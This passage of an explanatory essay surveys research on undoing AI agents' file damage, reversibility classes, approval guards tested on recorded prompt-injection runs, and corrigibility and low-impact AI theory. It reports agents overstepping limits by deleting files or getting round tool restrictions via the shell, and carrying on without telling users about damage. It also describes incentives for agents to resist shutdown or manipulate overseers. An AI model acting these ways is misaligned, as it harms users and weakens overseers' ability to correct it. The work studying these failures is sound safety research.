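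OpenDev fills the gap by taking a snapshot of the whole project at every step that modifies files, so the baker can return to the moment between the price change and the script. It makes the snapshots with Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their work, and keeps them in a separate Git repository so that they don't mix with the user's own history. But the snapshots leave out anything outside the project folder, as well as files that the user has told Git to ignore, which often include large files and files with passwords.

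A file system can track more of an agent's changes, because every program has to go through it to read or write a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that records an agent's changes no matter which command made them.

| What the agent did | Operation log | Separate Git repository | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the menu with its editing tool | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |
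| Changed the menu with a shell command | Only if an editing tool had already saved a copy | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Changed a file that Git ignores with a shell command | Usually lost | Lost | Recoverable |
| Changed a file outside the project with a shell command | Usually lost | Lost | Recoverable |
| Emailed the menu to customers | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

Restoring a snapshot normally discards everything the agent did after it was taken. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes instructions in plain English, avoids this by keeping each command's changes in a separate layer. A user could undo the third of ten commands and keep the other nine.

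Some products ship with these safeguards switched off. Gemini CLI disables snapshots by default, according to *Checkpointing*. Nous Research made them opt-in for its Hermes agent because most users never roll back and the storage adds up, according to *Checkpoints and /rollback*. Snapshots do take up storage, but rare use is a poor reason to turn them off, since they are meant for rare losses. A user who discovers the setting only after losing a file can't use it to recover that file.

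### What 290 reports of damage have in common

Before designing YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and the rest described weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where project snapshots would not have helped.

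Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% involved a repair that took substantial effort, and 31% involved an easy repair. People rarely write about mistakes they can fix quickly, so permanent loss is probably much less common among agents' mistakes in general.

Some of the worst damage came from small errors. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is the shell's symbol for the user's home directory, and deleted that directory instead. In 77 reports, a product had restricted the agent's built-in tools, but the agent could get around the restriction through the shell. Blocking particular shell commands also works badly, because there are many ways to delete a file. In 28 reports, the software had dropped the user's instruction from a long conversation, which is what Summer Yue thought had happened with her inbox.

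In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so users can't rely on an agent to tell them when there is something to undo.

### How YoloFS works

YoloFS first puts an agent's changes in a holding area, called staging. The agent sees the menu with its new price, but the baker's real file stays the same until she reviews and accepts the changes. The agent can't accept them for her.

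YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the tidy-up script removes the allergen line, the agent can see that the menu changed and return to the previous snapshot.

Neither method helps when an agent reads something sensitive, such as a password, because reading can't be undone. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens files in locations she hasn't yet allowed or blocked. Her answer can cover one file or a whole folder, and it applies to every command that tries to open those files.

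Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program for tidying code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before going ahead in the eleventh. With YoloFS, Claude Code spotted the damage and reversed it in eight tasks.

In the remaining three, Claude Code saw the changes but treated them as normal. For example, a script copied a program to a new folder and then deleted the original, and Claude Code treated this as part of publishing the program. YoloFS still held the deletion for the user to reject, but the experiment had no human users, so it didn't measure how many would have rejected it. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. One wrongly deleted file would be much easier to miss after a job that changes 2,000 files.

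### Whether people face fewer and better decisions

Zhong and colleagues argue that undo lets users make "fewer, more informed decisions". They compared several agents on 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code needed the user's input an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it succeeded about equally often (99% and 98%). OpenAI's Codex also needed input 0.4 times per task, and it completed every task. It runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks only when a command needs to leave it. A sandbox reduces prompts about as well as YoloFS does, but the agent can still destroy files inside the sandbox.

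The count for YoloFS leaves out the final review. If the user reviewed the changes after each of these small tasks, she would act 1.4 times per task, more than without YoloFS. YoloFS reduces the number of user actions in long jobs, where one review at the end can replace dozens of prompts.

A good argument supports the claim that YoloFS makes decisions better informed. It asks about the user's login key when something tries to read it, whereas a prompt asking whether to run a build command doesn't show that a malicious component will read the key during the build. But in these tests a program answered all the prompts and chose "allow" whenever it could, so nobody has measured whether people judge better with this information.

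People give up on frequent prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Bui recommends saving "always allow" answers between sessions, so people don't have to approve the same thing every day. But a saved answer can permit too much. Zhong and colleagues describe Codex offering to stop asking about a command that edits files in place. Accepting would have let it edit any file with that command. Saving permission for a particular folder is safer than saving it for a command.

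### Five classes of action

A product that asks only before irreversible actions has to know which ones those are. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, with a suggested rule for each:

| Class | Meaning | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading a menu | Act |
| R1 | The earlier state can come back exactly | Editing a private file with a saved copy | Act, then tell the user |
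| R2 | A further step makes things acceptable at a known, limited cost | Cancelling a booking for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can take it back or make up for it | Telling outsiders a secret | Never act without explicit approval |

R1 has three conditions: the system has a full record of the earlier state, the person the agent works for can restore it without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A change to a backed-up public web page meets the first condition but fails the third as soon as a visitor reads the altered page.

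The class also depends on a tool's arguments, the details an agent supplies when it uses the tool. Using a file-editing tool only to preview an edit changes nothing, so that use is R0. A database tool might look up a price or delete every price, depending on the query. The first word of a query does not reliably show whether it will change data, because a query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for lookups, can call a function that alters data.

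Waghmare and Sufi therefore first class each tool by its most drastic use, then lower the class only for specific forms of use that their rules recognise. Anything unrecognised is R4. A system can also lower an action to R1 by saving a copy first, but only if it confirms the copy before acting and the action reveals nothing to outsiders.

Their registry classifies 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4, the worst class. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible. That figure is much lower because it counts calls rather than tools, and an agent may use a search tool many times for each message it sends.

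The registry's labels are its weak point. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and gave 148 of them a class. Only 75 of his classes matched the registry's, and 67 were more severe. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which are the hardest to judge, so agreement across the whole registry may be better. He agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels he checked.

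But he kept only one of the 31 R1 labels and moved the other 30 to classes that require asking. R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something and tell the user afterwards, so unreliable labels are most dangerous there. Many disagreements were about whether somebody else might have seen the change, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

### Testing the guard on recorded attacks

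Waghmare and Sufi also built a guard that pauses an agent for approval before actions in R2 to R4, and applied it to recordings of 2,158 earlier test runs. In some runs, an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent read, hoping to make it leak data or do other harm. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and the guard would have paused the agent before that action in all 29. A simpler rule, requiring approval before any action that writes something, would have paused it in 18.

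Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard prompted the user 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. It also caught eleven more attacks, but only because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak once an agent has read data, since the agent could put a password in the address it requests. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 attacks, the same as the simpler rule.

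All eleven extra attacks came from simulated work in Slack, an office messaging app. In the 21 ordinary Slack runs, prompts rose 38%, from 34 to 47. The total rose by only nine because the guard issued slightly fewer prompts in another part of the test. An office using this protection in Slack can expect noticeably more interruptions.

The guard also issued enough prompts to tire people out. Only 119 of the 770 successful ordinary runs would have finished without one. About 95% of the prompts in ordinary runs came from simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, where keeping copies of files would do little to reduce prompting. The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions, and all used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

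### When someone has worked on the file since

Waghmare and Sufi's most useful experiments tested whether recovery actually works. Even for a closed browser tab, the result depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three unless the page had saved it.

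Restoring a saved copy can also erase later work. Suppose a colleague adds "Rye £6" to the menu before the baker notices that the allergens are missing. If the baker restores the whole file from a snapshot, the allergen line comes back, but the rye disappears. In the researchers' tests, restoring a whole file erased the later work every time.

A three-way merge does better by comparing the version from before the agent's change, the agent's version and the current one. The first two show that the agent removed the allergen line, and the last two show that the colleague added rye, so the software can restore the allergen line and keep the rye. This worked in all four test files when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits touched the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

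In another test, an agent created a database table, and someone else later added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also destroyed the other person's row. Checking that the database matched its earlier state would not reveal this loss.

*Aegis OS* (2026) uses a similar three-way comparison when several agents work on copies of the same project, so that one agent doesn't overwrite another's changes. It can also run a test before accepting the result, which catches edits that don't conflict as text but break the program when combined.

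A menu has no such test. Suppose the colleague sees the £5 price and adds "Two sourdoughs for £9", and the baker then changes the price back to £4. The two edits are on different lines, so the merge succeeds, and the menu now offers two loaves for £9 when buying them separately costs £8. Restoring the original helps less as people build more on the altered version.

### Effects outside the computer

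*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent's files and its record of the conversation to the same earlier point, so that the agent doesn't carry on as though the abandoned steps had happened. The system can't reverse network requests or anything an outside service has done. If an agent had emailed 300 customers a menu without its allergen line, restoring the file would not change what they had received. The system does avoid repeating such actions, because it restores the earlier steps from a log instead of running them again.

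Deleting a published post, like deleting an Instagram picture, doesn't remove the copies that strangers have downloaded. People can make a leaked password worthless by changing it, but they can't change a leaked diagnosis.

Research on agents rarely addresses repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described the agent's tools, but only two clearly described recovery. Companies may have safeguards they haven't described, but users can't rely on safeguards they don't know about.

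When a message can't be unsent, the best approach is to delay sending it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back irreversible actions until the steps that belong with them are complete, and drops them if the work fails. *Cordon* (2026) holds them until it has checked the task as a whole. With either system, the emails could wait until the baker had looked at the menu. Delaying a message doesn't work when the agent needs the reply to continue. For example, it may have to ask a supplier for the price of flour before it can set the price of bread.

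### Making up for what can't be undone

Once an action has had effects outside the system, the remaining option is compensation, a further action that makes the result acceptable without restoring the earlier state. The baker, for example, can send her customers a second email with the allergens. Database engineers have planned for this since the 1980s by pairing each step of a long job with a step that compensates for it. *POLAR* (2026) applies a related idea before an agent acts, scoring how reversible an action is to show in advance what reversing it would take.

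In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study what happens when a user changes her mind while an agent is working. They argue that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". If the baker switches her party from an indoor dinner to a barbecue, the agent can freely rewrite its plan, but it has to pay a fee to cancel the restaurant and can't recover a payment that has already settled. A more capable agent faces the same costs once it has acted, but better tools can reduce them, such as a booking service with free cancellation.

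The method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and can't be exactly reversed. It keeps everything before that action, compensates for the action and replans the rest. In an experiment with 1,008 runs, an AI judge gave the results an average of 3.07 out of 5, against 3.17 for starting again from scratch, a difference small enough to be chance. Starting again discarded 11.41 completed steps per run, about 14.6 times as many as the method's 0.78. An agent that knew the final request from the beginning scored 3.79, so changing the request partway through still lowered the score.

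The emails and bookings in this experiment were simulated, so no customer had read the first message before the correction arrived. In the bakery, a customer with a nut allergy may already have eaten the bread. Even in milder cases, some people will read only the first email and miss the correction.

Someone must also decide whether compensation is good enough. Zhai and colleagues count an action as compensated when the result is acceptable under the user's new request, and Waghmare and Sufi leave the judgement to the person the agent works for. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the person who gives an agent permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. If an assistant cancels a colleague's flight by mistake and buys a later one, its user may consider the matter settled even though the colleague misses a wedding.

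They recommend that such people, even those who have never used the agent, get notice of what it did, a reference number for the action and a way to challenge it. Like Anthropic, they also want an agent to pause just before a step that is hard to reverse, with more checking when the effect is harder to repair.

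## Low-impact and corrigible AI: the argument for leaving things recoverable

Undo software lets people restore what an agent has changed, and developers instruct agents to prefer reversible steps. Both apply an argument AI researchers worked out years earlier, when they asked how a system should behave if its instructions are wrong.

Developers rarely describe everything people want, and they find some of the gaps only after a system has acted. They can then correct the system, but that doesn't restore anything it has already destroyed. So a system that may be wrong about what people want should avoid changes that would stop them from fixing its mistakes.

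*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its instructions. The designers can fix the instructions immediately, but the equipment stays broken. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that early mistakes can be especially harmful, because an irreversible step near the start of a long task limits which corrections are possible later. If an agent deletes the raw recordings before it edits a podcast, the producer can only ask for changes to the edited version.

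For correction to work, people must be able to stop or change the system, which is the subject of corrigibility research. There must also be something left to restore, which is the concern of research on low-impact AI.

### Accepting correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system should repair it or report the fault. The system must also preserve its creators' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

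A system that pursues a goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off or given a different goal. An agent with the goal of brightening photos, for example, will brighten fewer of them if either happens, so it scores better by preventing both.

Soares and colleagues use a simple model to show how hard it is to remove this incentive. The agent gets its ordinary score if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a separate score for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose it expects to score 10 by carrying on. If shutting down scores only 2, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down scores 20, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting both scores to 10 removes both incentives in this example. But Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to build only successors that obey the button, and to do its normal job well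 until someone presses it. They knew of no design that met all their conditions.

They also doubted two obvious remedies. One is to penalise deception, but the agent would still gain by finding a kind the penalty doesn't cover. The other is to make the agent unsure of its own goal. They imagine an AI that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what provides it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Uncertainty leads an agent to defer only if it covers whether to act at all. A photo app that is unsure whether people prefer warm or cool colours, but assumes they want their photos changed, would have the same flaw.

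Researchers have since proposed partial solutions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that one agent design is corrigible in a broad range of simplified worlds. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method for converting almost any goal into a version that leads the agent to accept updates. The agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block updates without penalty, so it gains nothing by actually blocking them. Hudson tested the method in gridworlds (tiny simulated worlds made of squares) and on language models through prompts.

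A system can also be too willing to accept correction. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents on 365 tasks in which someone falsely blamed their finished work for a later problem, and found that agents damaged correct work. Agents did this more often when they had just finished the work than when saved evidence supported it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls an agent submissive, rather than corrigible, if it follows any instruction, including malicious ones.

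### Changing as little as possible

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to make a powerful AI safe even if its goal was badly chosen. An AI that has to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. Instead of listing everything it mustn't do, they subtract a penalty for changing the world:

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score for its task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. u has an upper limit but R has none, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by doing its task extremely well.

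To measure R, they compare a world in which the AI is switched on with one in which it never is. Since every action changes something, they suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that took over the world would change many of them. An AI that served a voter apricots instead of biscuits might tip a very close election, but nobody could have predicted that, so the choice of food would hardly affect the probabilities.

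A system can be corrigible without having a low impact, or the reverse. A photo app that stops as soon as its user turns it off is corrigible, but by then it may have overwritten 10,000 of her originals. A program that changes one comma in each document has little impact, but it is not corrigible if it reinstalls itself whenever its user removes it.

### What finished work reveals about its maker

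Neither idea specifies what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a system can infer some of this from its surroundings, because people have already arranged them to suit themselves. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. She has been walking around the room, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have taken a shortcut at some point and broken it, so the robot can infer that she wants it whole. It learns little about whether she minds people walking on the carpet, because the carpet would look the same either way.

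The same reasoning applies to a published portrait with a visible blemish. Suppose 70 in 100 photographers would want the blemish gone, and four in five of those remove it before publishing. The blemish then remains in 44 portraits, 30 by photographers who want to keep it and 14 (32%) by photographers who would welcome the edit. That 32% is well below the action threshold of 0.6 for changes that are easy to undo, but an app that ignored the photographer's decision to publish with the blemish would use 70%, which is above it.

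This is a good reason to leave finished work alone, but a weaker one for leaving a draft alone, because the author may not have reached the blemish yet. The evidence also gets stronger with time. In the experiments, the longer the robot assumed Alice had been active, the more confidently it inferred what not to disturb.

Shah and colleagues tested an algorithm based on this idea in several gridworlds. In one, the robot was told only to reach a door, but a toy train would stop unless the robot gave it a battery. Methods that penalised every side effect let the train stop, because using up a battery is irreversible. The new algorithm inferred from the running train and a missing battery that Alice had been keeping the train going, so the robot did the same.

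The algorithm failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice had no reason to walk, because the robot had no evidence about that vase and broke it. Similarly, a photographer who has never looked at the location data hidden in her files hasn't shown whether she wants to keep it. The algorithm also needed a complete model of how the world works and a handwritten list of relevant features, which no app has for a person's photo library. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might ask Alice when the evidence conflicts with an instruction.

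### Putting a number on recoverability

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) measure how much harder an action makes it to reach other states of the world. This measure is based on each state's reachability, which is 1 if the world is already in that state and 0 if it can't get there. Otherwise, reachability shrinks with each step needed. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state two steps away has 0.81.

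Let a be the state after the agent acts, and b the state if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all n possible states s:

d = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(a, s), 0)

The "max" means that losses count and gains don't. The agent then subtracts a multiple of d from its reward for the task.

An example world consists of one document, which can be in its original state or an edited one. If the agent does nothing, the original state has a reachability of 1 and the edited state 0.9.

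- **Overwriting without a backup.** The original's reachability falls from 1 to 0, a loss of 1. The edited version has become easier to reach, which counts as 0. The average is 0.5.
- **Overwriting with one-step undo.** The original's reachability falls from 1 to 0.9, a loss of 0.1. The average is 0.05.

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their attainable utility penalty gives the agent a set of extra goals and measures how much an action changes its ability to achieve each one:

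penalty = Σ |Q(act) − Q(do nothing)|

Q is the best score the agent could still get on that goal. The agent doesn't pursue the extra goals, and the designers can pick them at random. This works because one change often affects many goals at once. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and what people really want may well be one of them.

Turner and colleagues used the vertical bars to count gains in ability as well as losses because they had shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, disabling the switch greatly increases what the agent can still achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. Counting gains gives a low-impact agent a reason to accept shutdown, so the method captures part of corrigibility.

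For the document, one extra goal could be to end with the original and the other to end with the edited version. The last column uses the average change, as Krakovna and colleagues do when they compare the two methods.

| Edit | Relative reachability, discount 0.9 | Relative reachability, no discount | Attainable utility, discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| One-step undo | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

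### From gridworlds to office work

Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five gridworlds, each with a different side effect to avoid.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its own off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
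| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Blocking a delivery to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate test. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it compared actions with doing nothing the way their method does and also counted gains. If they set the penalty too high, the agent never finished its task.

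SafeLife came next, with larger puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. According to *HarvestBench* (2026), SafeLife measures whether an agent destroys blocks of cells in its path. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported that an attainable utility penalty with a single random goal let agents finish their SafeLife tasks while avoiding many side effects.

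These results are encouraging but old, and the methods have been slow to spread beyond simulated environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that the methods require an agent to observe the state of the world, which it can't do on the open internet. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents rather than trained the agents to avoid them.

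Unauthorised changes are still common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, so users can't assume that a model made no unauthorised changes just because it completed the task. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but the rate still averaged 8.4% in tasks where the risk came from something other than ambiguity.

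In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied a penalty modelled on attainable utility to language-model agents. They used scores from weaker AI overseers in place of extra goals, and kept the rate of bad outcomes close to their targets.

### Compared with what?

Each penalty compares the world with a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

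The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the starting state can't be restored. Agents that used this baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, though it wasn't in their way. An agent looking after a baker's menu could have a similar reason to stop her colleague from adding rye bread.

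Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This baseline removes the reason to interfere with the customer, but it can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In a second test, agents earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

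Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment solves both problems. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. But it now has to predict the later effects of its actions, since an email scheduled for tomorrow has changed nothing yet. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash.

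### Who can undo it, and who wanted it

Even with a good baseline, the score has other faults, one of which is that each additional loss counts for less than the one before. Suppose there are ten documents, each either original or edited, giving 1,024 possible combinations. With no discount, permanently overwriting one document makes half of these unreachable and scores 0.5. The second adds 0.25, the third 0.125 and the tenth less than 0.001, though the tenth author has lost as much as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which could help, but someone would need to know the weights.

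The score also depends on whose options it measures. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility and a related method protect the agent's own options. An agent may be able to restore a document in one step when the author can't. In the study of privacy controls described earlier, people took 26 actions on average to use a control in their account settings. If the author needs that many, the original's reachability for her is 0.9^26, or about 0.06, and the edit scores 0.47, which is almost as bad as having no backup. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) accounts for such costs, and suggests that an agent refer the decision to a person when it can't guarantee an acceptable cost of undoing an action.

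The measure's most serious fault for default alterations is that an unwanted edit with an undo button gets a penalty of only 0.05, the same as a welcome one. YouTube kept the original files of the Shorts it retouched, so by this measure it did almost no harm, although viewers had already seen the smoothed faces. Increasing the penalty doesn't help. If an app earns 0.1 for smoothing a photo, multiplying the penalty by more than 2 would stop it from smoothing photos without being asked, but also from smoothing them for people who had asked, unless their requests earned it more. Waghmare and Sufi likewise say that their reversibility classes don't replace judgements about how severe an action is or whether anyone authorised it.

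### Nayebi's ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, deals with authorisation by making low impact one of five goals, in this order of importance:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Preserve other options, using a form of the attainable utility penalty.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi weights the goals so that success at the task can't make up for failing at a safety goal. An agent that smooths a photo without approval fails the first goal, however easy the change is to undo, so the ranking rules out the edit that scored 0.05. The third goal alone would allow it, because that goal covers only what the agent says, and an agent that never mentions the edit has said nothing false.

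Constantly asking people for approval has the same drawbacks as any constant prompt. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good, since a person may approve something harmful. The guarantee that people benefit assumes an overseer who refuses whenever the action looks worse than shutting down. Someone who clicks through frequent requests without considering them doesn't meet that condition.

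Nayebi lists several limits. The suggested tests of honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), but not yet for agents that use tools for hours. Designers have to set the weights by hand, and measuring impact is still an unsolved problem for open-ended work such as writing code. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

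Nayebi's proof for tasks with many steps also requires the agent to give each step less than a ninth of the weight of the one before. (If w is the weight on low impact and γ the discount per step, a margin of at most w has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total of more than 4w, so γ must be below 1/9.) Turner and colleagues used a discount of 0.996. An agent that met Nayebi's condition would hardly plan ahead, so the proof offers little assurance about agents that do long tasks.

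### From an agent's next action to a company's default

This theory is about how an agent chooses its next action. A company that turns on photo retouching makes one choice that applies to millions of people, and only some of the argument's premises hold in that case.

Uncertainty about what people want is a problem for companies that alter creators' content, as it is for AI agents. An agent working for one person can learn that person's habits, but a company that picks one setting for a million creators can be almost sure that some of them will object. The company also has less excuse for guessing, because it can spend months testing a feature on volunteers before launch, whereas an agent in the middle of a task may have to act or stop.

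The assumption that people will notice and correct a mistake is much weaker when a company alters their content by default. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file damage, and in those where it was clear when the user noticed, 83% noticed at once and 10% only later. Those users had given an agent a job and could look at the result, whereas the creators whose Shorts YouTube retouched hadn't asked for anything and had no reason to check.

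Corrigibility theory is about a system's makers being able to correct it, so it applies poorly to the people whose content the system alters. An image model that obeys Meta perfectly is corrigible even while it alters photos of people who object. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* names the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the user as parties who may have a claim on an agent's behaviour, and treats the choice between them as partly a question of governance. The father in the birthday photo is none of these. For the argument to protect creators, a company would have to give them the kind of control that the theory gives programmers, including the ability to turn a feature off and have it stay off.

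Launching a feature also changes the baseline, because doing nothing then means continuing to retouch photos rather than showing them as their creators uploaded them. A company that compares each decision with the current state will therefore count switching the feature off as the disruptive change. It can avoid this by comparing every copy it shows with the creator's latest upload, which also leaves creators free to change their own work.

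Shah and colleagues' argument about finished work carries over best, provided creators could have made the change themselves. A guitarist who watched his clip before posting it has given good evidence that he accepts how his face looks. But he may have left out a Polish soundtrack because he couldn't afford one. The argument is therefore much stronger against smoothing his face than against dubbing his voice.
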